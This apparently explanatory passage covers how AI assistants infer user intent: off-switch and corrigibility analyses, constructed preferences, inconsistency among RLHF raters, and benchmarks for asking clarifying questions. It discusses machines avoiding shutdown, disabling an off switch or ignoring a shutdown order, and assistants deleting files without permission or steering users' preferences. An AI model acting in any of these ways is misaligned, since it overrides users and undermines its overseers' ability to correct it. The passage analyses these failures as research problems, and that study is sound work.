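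The advantage can become a disadvantage if the assistant's model leaves out something the user cares about. Suppose an assistant believes that users care only about disk space and the age of files. A user orders it to keep a large, old folder because the company's lawyers need it. No preference in the assistant's model could explain this order, so the assistant treats it as a mistake and deletes the folder.

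In simulations with ten relevant features, robots that lacked some of them disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than a blindly obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a test for missing features. If a robot has seen only one order and picks the preferences that best explain it, obeying should nearly always be the best action under those preferences. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, and checks for each one whether it would have obeyed based on that order alone. If it often would not have, its model is probably missing features, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this test improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them otherwise.

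*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an error that such a test would miss. Suppose the assistant records archiving to a private drive and archiving to the company's shared drive as the same action. It correctly predicts every order to archive and passes the test, but then puts private files on the shared drive.

### When the machine has nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the machine defers only because it is uncertain, so it has less reason to defer as it learns. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute bases an objection on this, called the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure about the colour, so it has a reason to listen when people talk about colours.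 But if every goal in its prior involves paperclips, it can't learn that people don't want paperclips at all, however much they object.

A machine that expects to learn more about what a person wants may resist being switched off even before it has finished learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their result assumes the person's decision is the machine's only source of information. If it has other sources, the machine might disable its off switch, learn from them, and then decide for itself.

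The assistant's prior may leave out what the user actually wants. In the project files example, suppose the assistant considers only two wishes for the files, deleting them (80% probability) and archiving them (20%), and assumes that the user errs 5% of the time, but the user wants the files left where they are.

1. The assistant proposes deletion and the user refuses. Its confidence that the user wants deletion falls from 80% to 17%.
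2. It proposes archiving and the user refuses. Its confidence returns to 80%.

Ten more rounds would not change this. The assistant assumes that one refusal in every pair must be a mistake, so if it also estimated the user's error rate from these refusals, it would arrive at 50%. This is above the 38% at which waiting stops being worthwhile, so it would delete the files without permission.

One reply is that the problem is the prior, not that the assistant defers less as it learns. If "leave them" had been among the possibilities, the same refusals would have been evidence for it. An assistant with the right possibilities and the right model of the user would eventually learn what the user wants and could then stop deferring without doing harm. This seems correct, but the method's safety then depends on a prior that nobody knows how to write for human goals in general. A prior over every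 possible goal would include the right one, but Carey points out that reasoning over all possible worlds and goals is intractable, so real systems would need shortcuts, which can contain errors.

In Carey's main example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2-52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In one machine out of ten, the programmers have typed a plus instead of the minus. The faulty machine calculates the risky action's value as 2 or 54, both better than 1, so nothing it learns about $\theta$ can change its choice, and it ignores an instruction to shut down. The person loses 50 when the machine is faulty and $\theta=1$, which happens 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5. The person can never gain more than 2, so the machine does more harm than good overall.

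Hard-coding the machine to obey the shutdown command restores an average gain of 0.9, but only if the machine can't avoid the situation where someone could give the command. A faulty machine that can avoid it will. A large reward for shutting down doesn't solve the problem, because then even the correct machines switch themselves off. Carey wants a small, verified shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system is wrong, and thinks an assistance game could include one.

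Deference can also fail when the prior is correct and the person is perfectly rational. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) prove that a machine with private information sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. Suppose an assistant knows that deleting some files is harmless because a complete backup exists, but it can't tell the user. A user who wants to keep the files would refuse the deletion, so the assistant does better by not waiting for approval. Letting the machine and the person communicate never lowers their joint reward, but Garber and colleagues found that limited communication can make the machine defer less.

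### What the prior and the model of the person settle in advance

A machine can learn which of two goals a person has by interacting with them if its prior includes both goals and they would lead the person to act or answer differently in some situation that arises. For example, an assistant can learn whether a user wants disk space or privacy if the computer has a second drive or the assistant can ask. If the remaining goals never produce different behaviour, the machine can only act on their average. A robot that can only narrow a paperclip's value to the person to between 0 and 1/3 will act as if it were worth 1/6.

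No amount of interaction distinguishes the sensible planner and reward, $(p,R)$, from the reversed pair, $(-p,-R)$, because both predict the same behaviour. For any data $d$, including answers to questions, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(p,R\mid d)}{P(-p,-R\mid d)}=\frac{P(p,R)}{P(-p,-R)}.$$

The ratio stays at its starting value. Assistance games avoid this problem by assuming that the person plans. In the original game, the person plays optimally. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxes that assumption, but the machine still needs a model of how the person chooses.

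Laidlaw and colleagues gave players the house blueprints, so they could compare their models of players with real players pursuing a known goal. Two models that assumed nearly optimal play completed about 80% of a house in the first three minutes, while real players completed 25%. A model that combined planning with imitation of five real players completed 26%, and assistants trained with models of this kind generally worked best. Outside a game, researchers rarely know exactly what someone wants, so they can test whether a model predicts a person's actions but not whether it has separated the person's goals from their mistakes.

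The standard game also assumes that the person knows $\theta$ from the start. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a robot that helps someone who is still learning which options they like, and warn that methods that treat choices as nearly optimal can fail here. For example, a user who has never worked without the old project files may not know whether they would miss them.

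## Whether people have a settled preference to report

The calculations about asking, like the standard assistance game, assume that the user already has a preference, even if the assistant doesn't know what it is. But someone who types "clear out my old project files" may only want a tidier disk and may never have thought about keeping a copy. If the assistant asks "Archive or delete?", this user will probably still pick one.

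### Answers without opinions

Between 1956 and 1960, researchers asked the same American voters the same political questions at roughly two-year intervals. Philip Converse reported in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if they had answered by coin toss.

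Voters' answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third as well as their answers in the second did. If voters had changed their answers because their opinions drifted over the four years, the more recent answers should have been the better predictor. Converse found only one plausible model that fitted this pattern, in which some people have a firm opinion that never changes and everyone else answers at random. Researchers call these random answers non-attitudes because the people who give them have no underlying opinion on the question.

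If a share $s$ of the voters have a firm opinion and the rest toss a coin, the share who take the same side twice is

$$s+\frac{1-s}{2}.$$

Setting this to 13/20 gives $s=0.3$, so 70% of voters would have no opinion on a typical question. A third interview would not show which voters these are, because a quarter of the people who answer at random will give the same answer three times. In this example, those random answerers would make up 37% of the voters who never changed sides.

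The model fitted almost perfectly for just one question, about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of voters had a real opinion on it. The model fitted the other questions less well, which Converse attributed to a small third group who really had changed their minds.

Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, reviews the main objection, that voters had stable opinions but the questions measured them badly. Converse had partly answered this by showing that voters who raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in their interviews gave much more stable answers to the standard question about it, so the question worked for people who already cared. Smith thinks both sides draw the line too sharply, because many people understand a question but have no firm view and form an opinion when they hear it. Still, Smith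 finds good evidence of hidden non-attitudes. In experiments, offering "don't know" as an explicit option typically raised the share who chose it by 20 to 25 percentage points. In a 1956 study, between 14% and 47% of the people who could not define a term in a question gave an opinion on the issue anyway.

The voters Converse surveyed were more consistent about jobs than about foreign policy, so people are probably even more consistent about their own files. But some requests to an assistant involve choices the user has never considered, such as which licence to put on a piece of software.

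### Preferences that depend on how someone asks

People can care about an outcome and still have no ranking of the options until they have to produce one. Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviews two decades of experiments and concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering. Much of the evidence comes from preference reversals, in which two ways of asking for the same preference produce opposite answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of bets like this one:

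| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% for $4 | 1% for $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% for $16 | 67% for $2 | $3.94 |

The students chose which bet they would rather play from each pair, which had one safe bet and one long shot. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Anyone who prefers the safe bet should ask at least as much for it as for the long shot. But 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet.

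Carelessness would have produced reversals in both directions, but 83% of the students never made the opposite reversal. The students also rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they later reversed them, so they weren't indifferent. These bets were imaginary, so Lichtenstein and Slovic also had 14 students play for real money. Even after the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider, these students put a higher price on the long shot in more than half the cases where they had chosen the safe bet.

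Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards. A choice between bets has no such starting point, so the odds matter more. An observer could treat the choice as the real preference and the price as a mistake, or the other way round. The observer can't tell from the answers alone which reading is right, and would need a normative assumption to decide.

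Slovic reports that economists eventually made the reversals disappear in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The students in those markets may have discovered what they had preferred all along, or the penalties may have given them a preference they didn't have before.

The effect also appears outside gambling. In another experiment that Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other participants saw the same two programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4% of them would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. An assistant could therefore reach opposite conclusions about what its user prefers depending on whether it asked "Which do you prefer?" or "How much would you pay for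 the difference?"

### Raters who contradict themselves

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar problems in two public datasets of human ratings. In PRISM, people score language models' responses in conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model's measure of similarity to find pairs of closely matching items that the same person had rated, and counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. They found inconsistent ratings in 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

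Both figures probably overstate the problem. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 involved identical responses, and a person can reasonably give different scores to different responses. In PluriHarms, the researchers judged that one prompt was more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 71% of the ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

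The clearest cases are 44 pairs in PRISM in which someone gave different ratings to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, mostly because they could think of no reason to like such a response more on one day than another. They classified 14 as constructed preferences. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Such an answer can seem balanced or evasive. They attributed four cases to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled opinion. Since they selected all 44 for being inconsistent, these numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

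The paper reports, as its main result, that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. But the 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6. The verdicts come from simulated panels of five raters. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of only the more consistent raters reached a different majority verdict on 17 prompts, and panels of only the less consistent raters did so on 11. The paper does not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

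This part of the study also measured inconsistency differently, by how much a person's ratings varied within a topic such as self-harm, compared with random selections of that person's ratings. The more consistent raters judged prompts to be more harmful on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. But prompts about self-harm can differ widely in harmfulness, and a rater who distinguishes carefully between them would count as inconsistent on this measure. The leniency may therefore partly reflect careful judgment.

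Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many of the judgements used in training probably rest on stable preferences, especially those between a clearly better and a clearly worse response. They also accept that someone who picks one response 75% of the time may have a weak preference worth learning from. They say it is an open question whether filtering out inconsistent raters would improve reward models.

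### Why raters disagree with one another

Consistency doesn't guarantee that raters are all answering the same question. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be perfectly consistent, and so will someone who always takes it to mean "supportive". Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied why raters disagree in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where several people had judged each pair of responses. Preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and assigned causes, often more than one per pair. Some of the commonest were:

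| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Two valid readings of the request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

These shares are approximate, since the researchers agreed only moderately well about the causes. In one ambiguous request, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server's qualities, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Most of the requests came from real users, so the raters had to guess what someone else had meant. Asking the raters again would not have recovered the user's intention, even if their answers were consistent.

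Saravanan and colleagues proved that an even split of votes can have several explanations, but the scores from standard reward models don't reliably reflect the split at all. Zhang and colleagues found that these models favoured one response about as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed, even after training on every individual vote. A language model trained on such scores would learn to confidently pick one reading of the PostgreSQL request.

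### Whether intent alignment needs an intention

Some writers on AI alignment argue that intent alignment is not a coherent goal, because people have conflicting urges rather than a single intention, and a company has even less of one. An assistant can ask what an instruction means, but the answer will contain new ambiguities, so at some point it has to stop asking and use its own judgement. It also has to settle conflicts that its principal never considered, such as how much detail to sacrifice for a shorter summary. To settle them all in ways the principal would endorse, it would need to know what the principal would want after long reflection. It would then be following a theory of the principal's values, because the principal never had an intention about most of these cases.

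Others largely accept this argument for the long term, because people have few long-term intentions. But they use "intent alignment" more narrowly to mean following instructions as the person meant them at the time. If a user meant "archive" by "clear out", the instruction has a correct interpretation, even if the user doesn't know what they want from the next ten years.

Critics reply that short-term instructions raise the same difficulty. Suppose a disgruntled programmer takes over the channel that carries an assistant's instructions. The assistant must decide whether to obey, and it can't determine that from the instructions. This is a serious problem, but it concerns who the principal is, and the real principal may have a clear intention.

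The narrower position therefore holds up for many everyday requests, though it is little help with an instruction like "look after my files from now on". Even there, the goal of doing what the user wants keeps some meaning, because a user with no preference between archiving and deleting may still be quite sure that they don't want to lose their tax records. An assistant that knowingly deletes those records is not trying to do what the user wants.

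Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that some preferences are incomplete even when people have thought hard about them. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option and yet not consider them equally good, because freedom and security are good in different ways. They call this a preferential gap, and cite experiments that found people have such gaps.

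Small improvements distinguish a gap from indifference. Someone who considers two options equally good will take whichever comes with an extra dollar, but an extra dollar won't settle whether to emigrate. One way to represent this is to give each option a range of values. Suppose staying is worth 2 to 7 and leaving is worth 3 to 8, depending on how the person weighs freedom against security. If the person prefers an option only when its lowest value is above the other's highest, they have no preference here. Adding 0.5 to either option doesn't change that, because the ranges still overlap.

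An ordinary reward function gives each option a single number, so for any two options it either ranks one above the other or rates them equal. The ten-test search with daily fees has the same limitation. A person with a preferential gap would still have to do something in each test, so the search would produce a value to within about 0.002 even though the person has no such value.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that an AI system with a complete ranking might reliably push people towards particular careers or forms of society before they had formed a preference. They accept reward functions for narrow tasks, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. For a general-purpose assistant, they would aim for the standards a good assistant should meet rather than the user's preferences. These standards give the assistant a target when the user has no preference, but someone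 has to decide what they are.

### What a question does to the answer

If the user already meant "archive" but didn't say so, asking "Archive or delete?" reveals a preference the user held before the question, and any clear wording should get the same answer. The earlier calculations of an answer's value apply directly to this user.

A user who only wanted a tidy disk may form an intention while reading the assistant's question. They might remember that a client could call, weigh that against the disk space, and decide to archive. The assistant couldn't have discovered this intention beforehand because it didn't exist, but an assistant that follows it is still doing what its user wants. Slovic quotes a description of survey designers as working "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". The formula for the value of information doesn't cover this case,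 because it assumes that the question leaves $\theta$ unchanged.

Other users still have no intention after the question, and type "delete" because the assistant seems to need an answer. Recording that answer as a lasting preference would be a worse mistake than obeying it once, because the assistant might delete next year's files based on a word the user barely thought about. An explicit "I don't mind" option would let many of these users admit they had no intention, and the assistant could then archive the files, since that is easy to undo. The option would be misleading for someone with a preferential gap, who may mind a great deal but need more time or information, or reasonably want to leave the decision open.

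When there is no prior intention, the wording can decide the outcome. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 users have one, with the usual 70% meaning "archive", while the other 400 agree to whatever the assistant suggests:

| The assistant asks | Users with an intention who choose deletion | Users without one who choose deletion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shall I delete them?" | 180 | 400 | 58% |
| "Shall I archive them instead of deleting them?" | 180 | 0 | 18% |

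An assistant may steer its users like this by accident, and the effect can last. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their original preference was weak or uncertain. If a user agreed to deletion only because the assistant suggested it, they may later say sincerely that they like a clean disk.

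Steering can also be deliberate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a system rewarded for carrying out instructions across many situations has an incentive to persuade its user to give easier ones. It would then be doing what the user wants, but only because it had influenced what the user wants. Doctors face a milder version of this problem when they ask patients to choose a treatment. Slovic describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that a doctor who explains the options helps construct the patient's preference, and should do so consciously while taking care not to dominate the patient.

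A developer can measure how much the wording matters by giving different versions to different users at random. In the example, the gap between 58% and 18% means that 40% of users go along with whatever the assistant suggests, but the developer can't tell which users they are. Asking the same user again is unreliable, because someone who formed an intention in response to the first question may repeat it as firmly as someone who had it all along. The assistant would need to know how that user would have answered a different first question, which it can't find out once it has asked the original one.

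## Whether language models notice missing information and ask for it

Many users know what they want but leave part of it out of their instructions. An assistant can get the missing part by asking, but only if it notices the gap and judges the question worth the interruption. Researchers usually test this by taking a complete instruction, such as "move my 2019 project files to the external drive", removing a detail or two, and giving the assistant what is left. A second language model often plays the user and answers the assistant's questions from the complete instruction.

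### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions based on Google queries. Human annotators had marked 575 of these as ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions.

When the researchers asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly labelled 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the researchers asked for an answer instead, the same models nearly always gave one. Even the models that most often asked for clarification did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made their answers more accurate, but they asked for clarification even less often.

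The models may have recognised less than this suggests. Several also labelled more than half of the clear questions as ambiguous, and a model that labels nearly everything ambiguous will catch most of the ambiguous questions. GPT-4 had the opposite bias: it got about 90% of the clear questions right but at most 27% of the ambiguous ones. Asking the models for an answer also made them less likely to ask for clarification. Su and Cardie suspect that training teaches models not to express uncertainty because human raters reward direct answers, but their experiment didn't test this.

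*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) found a similar gap in newer models. In the study's puzzle, a person describes a piece and a model has to pick it out of 24. The researchers gave three models recorded instructions, and separately had each model estimate how likely each piece was to be the right one. When the models saw the pieces as images, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%.

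Vaguer instructions led to more mistakes, and the models' estimates became correspondingly less certain. Adding similar-looking pieces also led to many more mistakes, but uncertainty rose only about a fifth as much. Often the model's top choice changed from the right piece to a lookalike, with almost the same confidence. A reader can spot vague wording from the instruction alone, but has to compare the instruction with the surroundings to spot ambiguity caused by lookalikes. An assistant with this weakness might question "get rid of that old stuff" but not "archive the Henderson folder" on a disk with two Henderson folders.

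The study also examined whether people can catch such mistakes. It showed 210 participants recorded moves, in most cases without the board, and asked whether they would accept each one:

| The model's message | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| With the description, and doubt expressed on about half the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
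| With the description, and doubt expressed when the model's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |

No real assistant could produce the third kind of message, because the researchers used the answer key to decide where to express doubt. The fourth kind is feasible, but it helped participants less than the description alone. An assistant that isn't good at detecting its own mistakes may therefore help users more by stating exactly what it did ("I archived the Henderson folder from 2019") than by saying how sure it is.

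Better prompts can get models to ask some of the questions they would otherwise miss. Matsnev tested five models on tasks, half of which lacked an important detail. The agents rated their uncertainty about the request separately from their confidence in the next action, and asked for clarification whenever the uncertainty rating passed a threshold. On simulated household tasks, this raised the average F1 score by 73% over agents that gave a single confidence rating. F1 here combines the share of incomplete tasks on which an agent asked for clarification with the share of its questions that were justified.

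### What missing details cost in long tasks

A wrong guess about Annie wastes a few seconds, but an agent that guesses wrong at the start of a long job may build hours of work on the mistake. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made 285 incomplete versions of tasks from three existing agent tests, which cover tool use, office work in a simulated company, and code repair. They removed information about the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the context, then ran agents on each version several times. If every run failed, they classed the missing detail as critical. They discarded versions that had become different but complete tasks, as when "find all users aged 18 to 34" turns into "find all users".

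An agent could then attempt each task with or without a tool for asking a simulated user. The table gives the share of tasks on which at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Model and type of task | Complete | Details removed | Details removed, can ask | Runs in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, tool use | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2, tool use | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
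| Claude Sonnet 4.5, tool use | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2, code repair | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, code repair | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, code repair | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

The large drop in tool-use scores partly reflects the study's design. The researchers kept only tasks that three leading models could complete, and chose the incomplete versions so that half of them lacked a critical detail. The scores therefore don't show how often missing details cause ordinary tasks to fail. The points that agents recovered by asking are more informative. The simulated user could supply every removed detail, yet Opus regained only 31 of the 53 points it had lost. In the office tasks, asking added at most about 7 points for any model, although GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs.

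Some of this shortfall comes from poor questions. When a language model reviewed the transcripts, its most common criticism was that a question combined several requests. It also flagged unnecessary questions in 38% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked anything.

These results suggest that *AM-Bench* overestimates the benefit of asking. It replaces the result of every run in which an agent asked something with that agent's average result when given full instructions. This assumes that the agent asks the right question, gets the right answer and uses it properly.

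How often an agent asks also depends on what it believes about the user's time. Pu and colleagues added one of three descriptions of the user to Sonnet 4.5's instructions for the tool-use tasks:

| How the instructions describe the user | Questions in 300 runs | Extra progress from asking |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
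| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a failure | 124 | 16.7 points |

Progress is the average share of a task's checkpoints that the agent passed. For the very busy user, 124 questions raised progress by 16.7 points, or 0.13 points each. For the available user, another 117 questions raised it by a further 7.1 points, or 0.06 each. When told that interruptions were burdensome, the model mostly dropped the less useful questions, roughly in line with the value-of-information formula. This is encouraging, though it comes from one model and one kind of task. The result also means that a developer can use one sentence, which the user may never see, to change how often an assistant guesses instead of asking.

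Agents that write research reports ask less. For *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, researchers removed the scope, technical terms or stated preferences from queries in three collections, and gave the results to three agents without mentioning that anything might be missing. A language model then classified each run by whether the agent asked the user, stated an assumption and carried on, or did neither. For the largest collection, with all three kinds of information removed, the results were:

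| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Did neither | Fall in answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% | 63% |
| Tongyi-DR | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% | 65% |

Stated assumptions were more common in another collection, where DR Tulu made them in 51% of runs. But in three of the four conditions, quality fell further when the agent stated an assumption than when it did neither, probably because agents mention an assumption mainly when the gap is large.

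The citations supported the agents' claims about as well as before, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect a problem. One query asked about using an inhaled drug to control bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, the report shifted towards patients coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

But a question about using this drug for bleeding is complete in itself, and a reader couldn't tell from it that the person had tonsils in mind. Pu and colleagues tried to discard such cases, but here they count as failures to notice missing information. Some of the agents' failure to ask is therefore less of a mistake than it appears in the table. Still, a pharmacist who heard the shorter question would probably ask what sort of bleeding it was, and an agent about to run many searches for a long report could do the same.

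These experiments all used models from before GPT-6 Astra, so their percentages are a poor guide to how often newer models ask. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests GPT-6 Astra alongside Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and others on 100 software projects with incomplete requirements. Each agent finishes asking questions before the evaluation starts, and then gets two scores. One is the share of projects that pass every acceptance test, and the other grades the agent's answers to questions about the requirements. Together, the scores can distinguish an agent that never found out what the client wanted from one that found out but wrote faulty code.

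### Finding the intended task by conversation

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a model finds out what to do, without having it do the work. The simulated user has a specific task in mind, such as buying a particular toy excavator, but starts with a hint like "I need something to keep him busy". The model can talk to the user for up to 15 turns and decides when to stop talking and start work. After each turn, in a separate conversation, it ranks 15 candidate tasks, one of which is correct. For the excavator, the other 14 are products from the same Amazon search. The list never appears in the model's conversation with the user, so the model can't just read out the options.

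The main measure is how often the right task is at the top of the ranking when the model stops talking. Guessing would achieve this about 7% of the time. A second measure also gives credit for near misses and subtracts a little for each turn:

$$1.5\left(1-\frac{\text{rank}-1}{14}\right)-0.02\,T,$$

where $T$ is the number of turns. A model that stops after five turns with the right task in third place scores about 1.19. Moving the right task up one place is worth about five extra turns, so this measure favours patience.

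Across 14 models, the average success rate was 22% for shopping, 28% for professional work and 32% for computer tasks. The best results were 54% for shopping, by the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B, and 61% for computer tasks, by Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 stopped after an average of 1.2 to 2.4 turns, depending on the type of task. Qwen3.5-9B continued for six to nine turns but still found the right product only 16% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-5.4.

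With complete instructions, all 14 models scored between 81% and 88% on the original shopping test, but they differed widely in how close they came to the right product when the user was vague, so weak shopping skills don't explain these results. The researchers turned the models' reasoning off or set it as low as possible, which may have reduced the scores. That's uncertain, because Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models generally asked fewer clarifying questions when they reasoned more.

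The paper's abstract compares the success rates of 22% to 32% with 48% for people, but the people had an easier version of the shopping test. Fifty participants took the assistant's place, but they dealt with only five products, and the user began with a fairly concrete description. On the same products, the median model succeeded about 25% of the time and the best model 37%. With so few sessions, the gap between people and the best model could easily be due to chance. The gap also varied by product. People found the right antacid in 67% of sessions and the best model in 38%, but nearly every model did better than people at finding the right dog treats.

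When the models read transcripts of the human participants' conversations, the median success rate rose from 25% to 49.5%, and eight models did better than the people who had held the conversations. Most models could therefore work out the right product from a good conversation but had failed to ask the necessary questions themselves. If this holds beyond the five products tested, training should focus on what models ask, since they already interpret the answers fairly well.

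### Training models to ask

Pranav M R and colleagues built a training method around details that they had hidden themselves, using thorough written descriptions of photographs:

1. A language model splits a description into separate details and writes a yes-or-no check for each, such as "Is the car red?"
2. The program hides between 1 and 15 details, favouring important ones, and a language model turns the rest into an ordinary request for a picture.
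3. The assistant sees only this request. It questions a simulated user, who has the full description and instructions to answer only what the assistant asks.
4. The assistant writes a final description for an image generator, and a judge model checks how many of the hidden details it contains.

The reward is the share of hidden details that the assistant recovers. The assistant tries each request 32 times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above their average. Most attempts recover the details that anyone could guess from the request, so those details earn little credit, and the assistant beats the average mainly by asking good questions.

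The researchers trained Qwen3-8B in this way and tested it on 78 new descriptions. When it could ask a patient user one question per hidden detail, the share of details it recovered changed dramatically:

| Version of the model | Without asking | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.8% | 27.7% |
| Trained with patient users | 13.6% | 78.2% |
| Trained with impatient users | 18.2% | 76.4% |

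The first column hardly changes, so the model learned to ask better questions and not just to guess better. Contrary to what was hoped, training with impatient users did not teach it to ask the most valuable questions first. Even when the test users were impatient, the version trained with patient users recovered slightly more (69% against 66%). The models were also poor at judging when to stop, and when they were allowed to decide, they asked fewer questions and recovered 7 to 13 points less.

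A preregistered study then compared the assistant trained with patient users to the untrained model. Each of the 76 participants used both, completing 456 sessions in total. In each session, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching picture, and answered up to 15 questions from the assistant, stopping whenever they liked.

| Average per session | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
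| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the picture's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row compares the final picture with one made from the participant's first request, on a scale where identical pictures score 1. The trained model's gain was almost twice the untrained model's, but both were small, and the scores don't measure whether participants liked the pictures better. Participants answered fewer questions from the trained model, but its questions were about 21 words longer, so each one took more reading and writing.

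This is good evidence that skill at choosing what to ask, learned from simulated users, carries over to real ones. The study doesn't test the separate skill of deciding whether to ask at all, because its assistant always asked another question until the participant stopped it. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) reward that decision separately in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*

Their method, CIGAsk, trains small models to answer questions about texts and tables. One example asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount" when the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model that had only been prompted to clarify asked, "Could you provide more context?", got the original question back in other words, and answered wrongly. The trained model asked which period the user meant. To reward such questions, the researchers use a frozen copy of the model and measure how much the user's reply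 increases the probability it gives to the correct answer $y^*$:

$$\log P(y^*\mid\text{conversation})-\log P(y^*\mid\text{conversation without the reply}).$$

If the reply raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward for the question is $\log 4$, or about 1.4, before scaling. If the reply only repeats the request, the reward is roughly zero. The copy must stay frozen, or the scoring would change as the model learned. When the model in training did the scoring instead, it asked about only 23% of the ambiguous queries.

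The reward for timing is simpler. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query. It loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one, or for asking about a clear one. Answering a clear query directly earns no bonus. Li and colleagues trained versions of a seven-billion-parameter model with each combination of rewards and tested them on financial questions:

| Rewards, in addition to one for the right answer | Asks if ambiguous | Asks if clear | Answer score |
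|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| For useful questions | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| For timing | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| For both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

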